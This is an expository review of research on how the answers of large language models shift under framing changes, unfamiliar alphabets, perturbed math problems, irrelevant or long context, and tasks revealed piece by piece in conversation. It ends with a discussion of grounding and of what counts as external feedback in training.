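Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave six models the disease problem and three similar ones. The models had to answer without a chain of thought, and all six showed large framing effects. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the safe option 97% of the time when the options were described as gains and 70% when they were described as losses. For Llama 4 Maverick, the figures were 84% and 5%.

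The gap shrank in every model when the model could first read two short notes about the options. After four notes, GPT-4.1's gap was only 4 points, but GPT-4o-mini's was 66, larger than the 60 it started with. Most of the notes counted against the gamble, so they may have pushed models towards the safe option without making them less sensitive to the wording. Chandramouli and Gernand also tested 198 students. Those who read at most one note chose the safe option 19 points more often when the outcomes were worded as gains than when they were worded as losses. This comparison is rough, because the students always saw the gains first and never saw the same scenario in both wordings.

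Reasoning models do much better on simple gambles. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, offered 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles for money. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 mostly chose the gamble with the better average payoff, and the wording had little effect on their choices. Conversational models were more sensitive to the wording than people were. Among closely related open-weight models, those trained for mathematical reasoning came closer to choosing by average payoff. The experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles, so its results may not generalize well to other decisions.

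Framing still affects the advice that reasoning models give. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes. They described the same odds in two ways, for example as an 80% chance of success or a 20% chance of not succeeding, and asked seven models to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". The answer changed in 32.4% of cases overall, 33.4% for GPT-5 and 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63% of cases, and all the other changes were to or from "uncertain". In a follow-up with three of the models, repeating a question word for word changed the answer much less often than reframing it, so random variation can't explain the result.

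The difference may arise because a gamble for money can be settled by calculation, while a request for advice usually can't. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) supports this explanation. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 were sensitive to framing in written scenarios, but judged the options equal every time when given the choice as pure mathematics. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that putting the probabilities into a standard form reduced the share of answers that changed from 34.2% to 6.7%. The models could treat the two descriptions alike, but they didn't reliably do so without help.

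### Analogies in an unfamiliar alphabet

Researchers can also change the rules of a problem, so that habits learned from ordinary examples give the wrong answer. Letter-string analogies are useful for this. If a b c d becomes a b c e, most people say that i j k l becomes i j k m, because the last letter moves forward one place.

Now suppose that the alphabet has been shuffled and begins like this:

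> x y l k w b f z t n j r

If x y l k becomes x y l w, what does b f z t become? In this alphabet w comes straight after k, so the rule is still to move the last letter forward one place. The letter after t is n, so the answer is b f z n. Someone who used the ordinary alphabet by mistake would answer b f z u.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave puzzles like this to people and to three GPT models. They used the normal alphabet, alphabets with 2 to 20 letters out of place, and alphabets made of symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people got 75.4% right, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did much worse with the unfamiliar ones. On puzzles with three added complications, such as reversed or doubled letters, people got 26% right and GPT-4 19.5%.

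Lewis and Mitchell were responding to a claim by Webb, Holyoak and Lu that GPT-3 could solve analogies about as well as people. In their reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb and colleagues argued that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. To find the letter after t, a solver has to locate t in an unfamiliar list, and models of the time were bad at counting positions in lists. So the team tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It used code to look up the positions of letters, without being told to, and did about as well as people. In 46% of its remaining errors, it had followed a different but valid rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

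The reply shows that GPT-4 could find the pattern in an unfamiliar alphabet when it had a reliable way to handle the list. It is weaker evidence that counting was the only obstacle, because some of the improvement may have come from extra reasoning. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only its answer, while the version with code usually wrote a long chain of thought. Lewis and Mitchell had also found that the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in combining that step with the rest of the puzzle.

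Lewis and Mitchell also tested people and models on grids of digits with one entry missing. GPT-4 solved 81% of the grids when the gap was in its usual place at the bottom right, but only 47.7% when the gap could be anywhere. People scored 71.5% and 77.1%. Counting doesn't seem to explain GPT-4's drop. GPT-4 also had no trouble finding the gap, since it gave the right position in all nine checks on a simple grid. A gap at the end may be easier for a model because the puzzle then amounts to predicting what comes next.

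These GPT models are now old, and the best current models solve the alphabet puzzles almost perfectly. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five recent models on a scrambled alphabet. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 scored 99.2% on puzzles with steps of one place and 97.3% on puzzles with steps of two. People in an earlier experiment averaged 51.5% with steps of two. But recent models still vary widely in this ability, and the weakest of the five, GLM-5.3, scored 58.7% with steps of one and 29.5% with steps of two.

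### Problems that need a new method

A small edit to a problem can make the familiar solution wrong. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH collection and wrote two variants of each, changing as little text as they could. The original method still works on the simple variant but fails on the hard one, which needs a more difficult method. Both variants have new answers, so a model that repeats the original answer is always wrong.

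One of the original problems is to find the probability that three people picked at random from ten at a round table are sitting side by side. There are 120 ways to pick three people and 10 ways to pick three neighbors, so the answer is 10/120 = 1/12.

In the hard variant, you pick the three people in order. The first must be sitting next to the second, and the second next to the third. The three must still sit together, but the second person picked must also be in the middle, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/12 × 1/3 = 1/36. In one attempt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly found that the three people must sit together, but it did not account for the order and answered 1/12.

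Huang and colleagues tested 18 models without letting them use any tools. These are some of the scores:

| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

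The top reasoning models did almost as well on the simple variants as on the original problems, but every model did much worse on the hard variants. The hard variants require harder mathematics, so the drop in performance alone doesn't show that the models reused the old method.

Huang and colleagues therefore read a sample of 20 errors on hard variants where the model had solved an easier version of the problem. They judged that 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's came from memorization, meaning that the model had used the old method or kept an old assumption without checking that it still fitted. The other errors included arithmetic slips, missed cases and gaps in mathematical knowledge. With a sample of 20, the true share for o1-mini could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

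Newer models also lose accuracy on rewritten competition problems. *RIDE* (2025) tested 23 models, including GPT-5 and Grok-4, and they lost an average of 21.7% of their original score. But *RIDE* rewrote the problems to make them harder, so these losses don't measure how often the newer models apply an old method where it no longer works.

Another of Huang and colleagues' experiments controls for difficulty by asking the same hard question twice, the second time with the original problem and its solution as a worked example. With the example, the large commercial models corrected 24% to 40% of their earlier errors. They also made new errors on questions they had previously got right, equal in number to 18% to 40% of the earlier errors. Most models therefore improved by less than 5%.

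Some of these changes would have happened without the example, because models often give different answers to the same question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the hard version of the round-table problem in only 10 of 20 attempts. Still, the new errors fit the idea that a worked solution to a nearly identical problem makes the one important difference easier to miss.

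## Changing what surrounds a problem

Outside a test, a model seldom receives a problem by itself. The problem may follow a long document, a page of search results or an hour of conversation, and much of that text may be irrelevant to the answer.

### Irrelevant text

GSM-NoOp, by Mirzadeh and colleagues, is the best-known early test of whether models can ignore such text. It adds irrelevant clauses to school math problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because small kiwis still count, but some models, including o1-mini, subtracted five and answered 185. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, depending on the model. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote the clauses to look relevant, though, and school problems rarely include a number for no reason, so the test is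 weaker evidence of how models handle text that is there by chance.

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) used text that was clearly not part of the problem. They generated random strings of three to eight letters, discarded any that were common in English, and joined the rest into passages of 10,000 tokens. They put a passage before each question as a separate message. They tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four collections: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from experts) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Each model answered every question 20 times without a passage and 20 times with one.

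GPT-5.5's overall accuracy hardly changed. Its largest loss on any of the four collections was 0.9 points, and GPT-5.4's was 2.1. These averages overstate how well both models ignore nonsense, because accuracy rose on some questions and fell on others, and the gains offset the losses.

Here is how that can happen with five invented questions:

| Question | Correct without the passage | Correct with the passage | Change |
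|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 40% | −60 points |
| B | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| C | 50% | 90% | +40 points |
| D | 20% | 40% | +20 points |
| E | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Average | 52% | 52% | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues used two measures that the gains can't cancel out. If Δᵢ is the change in accuracy on question i and there are N questions, then

instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δₙ|) / N, with n = N.

In the example, this is (60 + 0 + 40 + 20 + 0) / 5 = 24 points. The second measure, worst-tail degradation, is the average loss on the 10% of questions that lose the most. Ten percent of five questions rounds up to one, so the measure equals question A's loss of 60 points.

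Both measures would usually be above zero even if the passages had no effect. A model that gets a question right half the time might answer it correctly in 12 of one set of 20 attempts and 9 of the next. Zhang and colleagues estimated this chance variation by resampling the attempts made without a passage, and subtracted it. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, that reduced the instability from 4.6 points to 2.4.

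These are the corrected results for four of the models on MMLU-Pro, with reasoning switched off or, for Gemini, at its lowest setting:

| Model | Accuracy without a passage | Change in average | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 points | 2.4 points | 10.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 points | 4.6 points | 26.2 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 points | 5.9 points | 17.6 points |
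| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 points | 8.3 points | 47.3 points |

Mistral Large 3 lost only 3.6 points overall, but it lost almost half its accuracy or more on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did better after reading a nonsense passage, and its accuracy on GPQA rose by 8.5 points. Such improvements also violate the invariance requirement, because the passage contained no information about the answer.

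It is hard to predict which questions a model's accuracy will change on. When one model started getting a question wrong, a different model was no more likely to start getting that question wrong than any other. Zhang and colleagues split each model's attempts in half and found that mostly the same questions had changed in both halves, so the changes aren't just noise. Ambiguous questions were no more affected than clear ones. The passage was somewhat more likely to change a model's accuracy on questions it was already unsure about, but accuracy could rise or fall.

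### Length and reasoning effort

Even 10 tokens of nonsense changed some answers. Longer passages generally had larger effects, but GPT-5.5's worst-tail degradation stopped growing after 100 tokens. GPT-5.4's kept growing up to 10,000. Length also affected which answers changed. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens were almost uncorrelated with those caused by 10,000.

People don't normally put random letters in front of their questions, so Zhang and colleagues also tried web pages, random tokens, and conversations in which the model had answered other questions from the same collection. All of these made GPT-5.4's answers unstable, and the earlier questions and answers had the largest effect. This fits Golikov and colleagues' finding that models do worse when they have to solve several problems in one prompt.

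Reasoning before answering reduced the problem a lot. When GPT-4.1 wrote a chain of thought, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 points to 1.3, and its worst-tail degradation fell from 19.7 to 6.4. For GPT-5.4, even the lowest reasoning setting gave most of the benefit. The results in the table therefore overstate the problem for people who use these models with reasoning on.

Raising reasoning effort from medium to high did not reduce worst-tail degradation in either GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. At high effort, GPT-5.4 rarely made calculation errors, but it still sometimes applied the wrong rule or answered a different question from the one asked.

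Training can make a model more accurate but less stable. After Google trained Gemma 4 12B to follow instructions, the model's score on MMLU, an older collection of questions, rose from 58.5% to 78.5%, but its worst-tail degradation rose from 24.5 points to 40.7. OLMo 3 also became more accurate and less stable during a stage of training that used comparisons between better and worse answers. These comparisons are a kind of feedback, so training with feedback doesn't automatically teach a model to ignore irrelevant text.

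Long inputs can also hurt performance by making relevant facts harder to find. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether that was the only reason. They put the facts at the beginning, the question at the end and unrelated essays in between. In a separate check, they asked each model to copy out the facts and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B copied 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, yet its accuracy in answering was 24.2% lower than on the short versions.

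The essays might have been distracting, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. In one problem, the model had to find x₃, given that x₁ = 100, x₂ = x₁ and x₃ = x₂ + 46. Without the spaces, it answered 146. With 25,000 spaces, it wrote that x₂ equals 100 and then, three steps later, that it did not have the value of x₂.

They also blocked the models from attending to the filler. Accuracy still fell, even though the only remaining difference from the short version was the distance between the facts and the question. Accuracy also fell when the facts came immediately before the question, so distance can't be the whole explanation either.

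Results for the three large commercial models varied widely. With blank spaces as filler, GPT-4o lost 7 to 8.5 points on GSM8K, and a Gemini model gained 6 to 9. Both still added three numbers from a list of 50 without a mistake. Claude 3.5 lost only 4 to 6 points on GSM8K, but between 39 and 68 on MMLU. These models are now old, and GPT-5.5's steady averages suggest that 10,000 extra tokens now lower the best models' overall scores only slightly. Neither experiment tested inputs of hundreds of thousands of tokens, so documents of that length may still cause larger losses.

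Du and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They asked GPT-4o to copy out the relevant facts, then gave it a new, shorter prompt containing those facts and the question. This raised its score on a set of long-text tasks by up to 4%.

### Problems that arrive in pieces

In a conversation, much of the text before the latest message is relevant, and the model wrote some of it. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied what happens when a user reveals a task bit by bit. One example, from the 2025 version of their paper, is a problem about snowballs, which they split into five messages along these lines:

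1. How long will it be until Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is against his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60.
5. Two of them melt every 15 minutes.

The problem is easy with all five messages. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and 8 melt, so his supply grows by 12 an hour and reaches 60 after 5 hours.

After the fourth message, though, 60 / 20 = 3 hours looks like a complete answer. If a model gives that answer, the answer is part of its context when the fifth message arrives. The model should then start the calculation again. If it builds on its earlier answer instead, it might work out that 24 snowballs melt in 3 hours, add 1.2 hours to replace them, and answer 4.2 hours. That leaves out the snowballs that melt during the extra 1.2 hours.

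Laban and colleagues split about 600 tasks in this way and tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The tasks were writing Python functions, querying databases, calling software tools, solving primary-school math problems, describing tables and summarizing documents. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece of the task per message. Each conversation received the score of the model's best answer, so a model often had several chances to get a task right.

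Every model still did worse on every kind of task than when it received the original instructions in one message. Splitting the instructions also reworded them, but the rewording wasn't the main cause of the drop, because models that received all the pieces as a list in a single message kept 95.1% of their original performance on average.

The average loss was 39%, but Laban and colleagues also describe a fall from 90% to 65%, which is 25 percentage points. The 39% is a relative loss, measured as a share of the original score. GPT-4.1's results show why the two kinds of figure differ:

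| Task | One message | In pieces | Points lost | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 72.6 | 24.0 | 25% |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 46.0 | 47.0 | 51% |
| Tool calls | 94.7 | 62.9 | 31.8 | 34% |
| Table descriptions | 54.6 | 28.6 | 26.0 | 48% |
| Math problems | 91.7 | 70.7 | 21.0 | 23% |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 13.3 | 13.2 | 50% |
| Average | 76.2 | 49.0 | 27.2 | 38% |

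GPT-4.1 lost only 13.2 points on summaries, but that was half its score. Relative losses give low-scoring tasks as much weight as high-scoring ones.

### Lost ability and lost consistency

A lower average could mean that a model can no longer solve some tasks at all, or that it solves them only some of the time. To tell these apart, Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times and calculated two numbers for each task:

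- Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the ten scores, which is roughly how well the model does when things go well.
- Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, which is the gap between good runs and bad ones.

Averaged over all tasks, GPT-4.1's aptitude fell from 82 to 71 when the instructions came in pieces. Its 10th-percentile score fell from 68 to 24, so its unreliability, the gap between the two, rose from 14 to 47. Across all 15 models, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%.

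The unreliability figure is so high partly because of how it is calculated. On a task graded only as right or wrong, a model that succeeds in seven runs out of ten has a 90th percentile score of 100 and a 10th percentile score of 0, which gives it the maximum aptitude and the maximum unreliability. Separating the two measures is still informative, because aptitude would have fallen much more if the models had become unable to solve particular tasks. Instead, they could usually still solve a task in some conversations but failed in others.

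Making the models less random did not fix this. At a temperature of zero, where a model picks the most probable token, GPT-4o's unreliability almost disappeared when it received everything in one message, but stayed at around 30 points in conversations. Laban and colleagues explain that a difference of one token in an early reply can change everything that follows.

The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions about what the user wanted. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also became unreliable when Laban and colleagues split complex tasks into only two messages, so the number of messages may not matter much.

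Laban and colleagues think real conversations would go worse, because their simulated users never gave up or caused misunderstandings and always supplied everything the model needed. They may be right, but real users can also be more helpful than simulated ones. A real user who saw the answer "3 hours" might object that the snowballs are melting, while the simulated user gave the next piece of the problem.

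### Newer models

The same team repeated the experiment in early 2026 with models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average relative loss shrank from 39% to 33%. Results improved most in Python, where some models lost only 10% to 20%.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, tested eight models on 414 tasks adapted from the same collection. Average accuracy fell from 91.7% to 55.4% when the instructions came in pieces, a loss of 36.3 points or 40% of the original score. This doesn't mean that models have stopped improving since the retest, because Chen, Chen and colleagues counted only the final answer and used a different mix of tasks and models. Four of the newer models had these scores with one message and with several:

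| Model | Python functions | Math problems | Database queries | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% → 93% | 95% → 77% | 94% → 43% | 87% → 41% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% → 99% | 97% → 73% | 99% → 42% | 98% → 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98% → 95% | 98% → 56% | 93% → 36% | 94% → 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% → 88% | 95% → 65% | 94% → 42% | 95% → 51% |

The coding results show that models can avoid large losses in conversation. Chen, Chen and colleagues suggest that recent work on coding assistants may explain the improvement, since people often use these assistants in long exchanges. But the improvement has not carried over to the other tasks.

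The database test itself may also be lowering scores. Five of the eight models solved 45 or 46 of the 107 database tasks in conversation, although they ranged from fairly small open-weight models to GPT-5.6 Luna. Models of such different ability would be unlikely to get such similar scores if their reasoning were the only limit. One possibility is that some conversations leave it unclear what the final query should contain.

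Chen, Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when users consider changing their minds. In one example, a customer who is buying four bags suggests buying two instead. The total stays at $300 if the customer drops the idea and falls to $150 if they go ahead. Compared with ordinary conversations that gave the problem in pieces, accuracy fell by a further 8.1 points when users rejected their own suggestion and by 5.5 when they accepted it. The models made similar errors when the whole exchange was in a single message, so the number of messages can't be the only cause.

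The wrong answers often contained the option that no longer applied. After a rejected suggestion, 60% of the new errors included the rejected content. Accuracy was 20.8 points lower than in the ordinary conversation after four rejected suggestions in a row, and 8.1 points lower after four harmless clarifications.

Even the good coding scores fell after small changes to the conversation. Gemini 3.7 Flash's Python score dropped from 99% to 68% when the user asked two clarifying questions that did not change the task, and to 44% when the user renamed the function. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) also found substantial losses across several families of models when users revised or redirected their requests.

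### Earlier answers or unclear intentions

Laban and colleagues emphasize one of the two main explanations for why models get lost, which is the models' own earlier replies. They found that models often guess at missing details, give a full answer too soon, and then rely on it too much. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this reliance contextual inertia in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*. They collected conversations that ended in a wrong answer even though the model could usually solve the same problem from a single message. When they had GPT-4o classify the errors by source, it attributed 70% to 90% of them to earlier replies.

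These percentages depend on GPT-4o's judgment. One of its categories, earlier replies that seemed correct but were misleading, could easily include cases where the model had misunderstood the user. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also found that final answers resembled the previous reply about equally closely whether those answers were right or wrong. So relying on an earlier reply isn't always harmful, but it causes errors when the model fails to notice that the reply was wrong.

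Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, put the blame on unclear intentions. In their view, it is reasonable for a model to guess when information is missing, because users want a helpful answer. The trouble starts when the user says nothing about the guess and simply adds another detail, which the model may take as approval. They express the chance of a given response R, after a conversation C, as

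P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C),

where the sum covers every intention I that the user might have. P(R | I) reflects how well the model carries out a task it has understood, and P(I | C) reflects how well it works out what the task is. If the conversation leaves several intentions open, a model may choose the wrong one and then carry it out perfectly.

To test this, Liu and colleagues had a second model read the conversation and rewrite it as one complete request. This raised GPT-5.2's score from 48.5% in conversation to 72.6%, compared with just over 90% with full instructions. For GPT-4o-mini, rewriting raised the score by 20 points, while a system for remembering facts from the conversation raised it by only 3, so forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem.

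However, the improvement fits both explanations. The model that answered the rewritten request no longer saw its own earlier replies, so the rewriting both removed wrong answers from the context and clarified the user's intentions.

Another of Laban and colleagues' experiments separates the two better. At the end of a failed conversation, they told the model that its earlier answers were wrong, listed all the requirements again and asked it to try once more. By then the user's intentions were as clear as they could be, but the earlier replies were still in the context. These are GPT-4o's scores on four kinds of task:

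| How GPT-4o received the task | Score |
|---|---|
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9% |
| One piece at a time | 59.1% |
| One piece at a time, then a correction and a full list | 76.6% |

The final message recovered a little over half of the loss. Unclear intentions can't easily explain the rest, since GPT-4o had the same list of requirements as in the one-message version. The remaining loss is good evidence that the earlier conversation itself hurts performance, and that telling a model it is wrong doesn't fully reverse the effect. But the large improvement suggests that clearer requests matter too.

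*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) argues that the two explanations can also describe successive steps in the same failure. Suppose a traveler asks for a flight no earlier than 6 p.m., and the assistant notes that the flight must leave before 6 p.m. Every flight it suggests from then on will be wrong. When the traveler rejects one, the assistant learns that something is wrong but not which of its notes to correct. Morosini and colleagues built a system that estimates which note most likely caused the error, then checks or deletes it. After a first wrong answer, the system reached the right one in 46% to 79% fewer further exchanges than the best alternative they tested.

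Training can also reduce the losses. The 2026 paper *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* describes a method that rewards models for holding back from answering when they lack information. It raised performance on Laban and colleagues' tasks from 62.6% to 75.1%. Liu and colleagues had argued that better training alone can't solve the problem because the conversation doesn't contain the missing information. Information is missing after the first few messages, but the user has supplied all of it by the end of these conversations.

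*Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training can largely close the gap between a model's performance on tasks that arrive in pieces and its performance on the same tasks given in one message. The only guide to what each model should answer was its own answers to the full, single-message instructions, so no one had to supply better answers than the models could already produce. For this failure, at least, the models mainly lacked a way to apply in conversation what they could already do with a complete request.

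## What counts as feedback, and how much of it models receive

The second premise of the argument about feedback is that models lack it. Some writers similarly complain that models lack "grounding", a word with at least three meanings, not all of which involve correcting errors.

### Three meanings of grounding

The oldest meaning is about how words connect to things. Someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-language dictionary would find every character defined by more characters, and would never find out which one means "tree". In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) explains that Harnad was building on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese produces perfect Chinese replies by following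 rules.

People can learn some words without encountering the things they refer to. Someone who can recognize horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the words "a horse with stripes". In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) distinguishes direct grounding, which comes through the senses and movement, from indirect grounding, which comes through other words. The Chinese dictionary becomes useful once you have learned enough of its words directly.

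In a second sense, a claim is grounded if evidence supports it. "Mark has 25 trees" is grounded if it follows from the problem, or if someone has counted his trees and found 25. Developers usually mean this when they talk about grounding a chatbot's answers in a company's documents.

Psychologists also use the word for what speakers do to make sure they understand each other. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) compare conversation to a piano duet, in which the players have to agree on the piece and keep adjusting to each other's timing. Speakers likewise rely on common ground (the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share) and update it from moment to moment. *Grounding in Multi-modal Task-Oriented Collaboration* lists evidence that a listener has understood, such as repeating the point, acknowledging it, or carrying on with the next expected step.

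That last kind of evidence can mislead a model, which is a failure of grounding in Clark and Brennan's sense. This may have happened in Laban and colleagues' conversations, when the simulated users carried on after the model answered too early.

Evidence and mutual checking can both expose a mistake, but connecting words to things doesn't do so by itself. Someone who has planted hundreds of trees can still add 12 and 13 and get 26, while a pocket calculator gets 25 even though its symbols aren't connected to anything. So a model's accuracy in arithmetic doesn't show whether its words have meaning.

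### Can text alone ground meaning?

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on form, the words themselves, has "a priori no way to learn meaning". In their example, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages without ever seeing the islands. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them. It manages small talk well enough, but when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with the things they refer to.

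Current chatbots can give sensible advice about bears because people have written a great deal about them. Bender and Koller could reply that useful advice doesn't prove understanding, since the reader supplies the meaning. That position is consistent, but it makes their claim less relevant to robustness, because if a system can give good answers without understanding, a lack of understanding doesn't explain its bad ones.

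Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, think that some language models do connect to the world. They distinguish five kinds of grounding and argue that referential grounding is the one that matters here. In referential grounding, something inside a system refers to a thing because of the system's causal history. For example, people saw trees and wrote about them, and the text shaped the numbers inside the network. When people rate a model's answers for accuracy, training favors internal states that help the model match both the world and the text. Mollo and Millière add that text prediction alone may be enough in limited domains.

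*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding, since the paper doesn't claim that these models understand language.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether other people's writing can connect a model to the world. But Bender and Koller's argument is about systems trained only on form, and developers now also train chatbots on human ratings and checked answers. Referential grounding also doesn't make a model's claims true. If a model invents a birthday for a real person, the claim is false because the name refers to that person. Correcting the error would require information about the actual date.

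### A test for external feedback

External feedback is information from outside the model that depends on whether the model's answer is right. A signal that would probably have been the same whether the answer was right or wrong isn't feedback on that answer.

A failed unit test usually counts as feedback. A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose a model writes a function to add two numbers, and the test gives it 12 and 13. The test fails if the function returns anything other than 25. A pass is less informative than a failure here, because a function that returned 25 for every input would also pass. The test can also contain a mistake, such as 26 typed as the expected result, which would make correct code fail.

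A retrieved web page provides feedback only when it is compared with the model's answer, because the page usually contains the same text whatever the model answered. If a model gives 1932 as the opening date of a bridge and the operator's website gives 1937, the mismatch is good evidence of an error. Agreement can be much weaker evidence that the answer is right, because the page may have copied a wrong date from the same source that the model learned it from. A model can also weaken the check by searching for its own answer, since a search for "bridge opened 1932" favors pages that contain that date.

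A second model's opinion counts as feedback to the extent that it rejects wrong answers more often than right ones. Two models trained on much the same text may share a misconception, and the second will then approve the first one's wrong answer. How often this happens depends on the kind of error. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found that a passage of nonsense made different models fail on different questions, so a second model could probably catch many of those errors. The fragile answers that Ishraq and colleagues studied tended to be on the same problems in every model, so a second model would help less with those.

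A user's "are you sure?" is harder to classify, because the model receives the same three words whatever the user's reason for asking. The question is feedback if the user asks it only when something looks wrong. If the user asks it after every answer, it carries no information about any of them, and a model that changes its answer in response is changing it at random.

### How much a check is worth

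Feedback comes in degrees, and its usefulness depends on how well a check catches wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a check passes all 70 right answers but also some of the 30 wrong ones.

| Wrong answers that pass | Right answers passing | Wrong answers passing | Chance that a passing answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | 3 | 70/73 ≈ 96% |
| 80% | 70 | 24 | 70/94 ≈ 74% |
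| 100% | 70 | 30 | 70/100 = 70% |

If f is the share of wrong answers that pass, the general formula is

P(right | pass) = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3f).

The check that passes 80% of wrong answers catches 6 errors, but a user who sees that an answer has passed should be only about 4 percentage points more confident than before. Combining weak checks could help more. Ten of them would together pass 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of wrong answers, nearly as good as the strong check, but only if they made their mistakes independently. Ten copies of one model, or ten models that learned the same misconception, would pass far more.

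Checks can also reject right answers. If the strong check wrongly rejected 20% of them, it would reject 14 right answers along with 27 wrong ones. If a model abandoned every rejected answer, about a third of those it gave up would be correct.

The same reasoning applies to "are you sure?" Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 answers right, and a user asks this after 10% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. The user then questions 7 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so a questioned answer has only a 28% chance of being right, and the model should take the question seriously. If the user asked after every answer, a questioned answer would still have a 70% chance of being right.

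### What models receive during training and use

In pretraining, a network receives feedback on every token it predicts, but this feedback only measures how well the prediction matched the text. If a web page contains the mistake "12 + 13 = 26", training on it makes the network more likely to predict 26 after "12 + 13 =", and a network that predicted 25 gets a worse score than one that predicted 26. Text still carries a lot of indirect information about the world, since people usually write 25. The feedback is least reliable on subjects where people are often wrong or the training data contain very little.

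Models also receive feedback from human raters, who typically compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers train a second network to predict these choices, then use its scores in reinforcement learning. Whether the ratings count as external feedback on correctness depends on what the raters can check. They can easily tell that Mark doesn't have 26 trees. On a long proof or a question about an obscure drug, they may approve most of the wrong answers that look good, like the check in the table that passes 80%. Even so, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which training on preferences reduced false claims, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

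The feedback is best on tasks that a program can check. Developers collect problems with known answers, or programming tasks with tests, and let the model make many attempts at each. Suppose a model tries the tree problem eight times, writing 25 in six attempts and 26 in two. Each right answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0, so the average is 0.75. In one simple version of the method, training then uses the difference between each reward and the average:

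- Right attempts get 1 − 0.75 = +0.25, and training makes their tokens more likely.
- Wrong attempts get 0 − 0.75 = −0.75, and training makes their tokens less likely.

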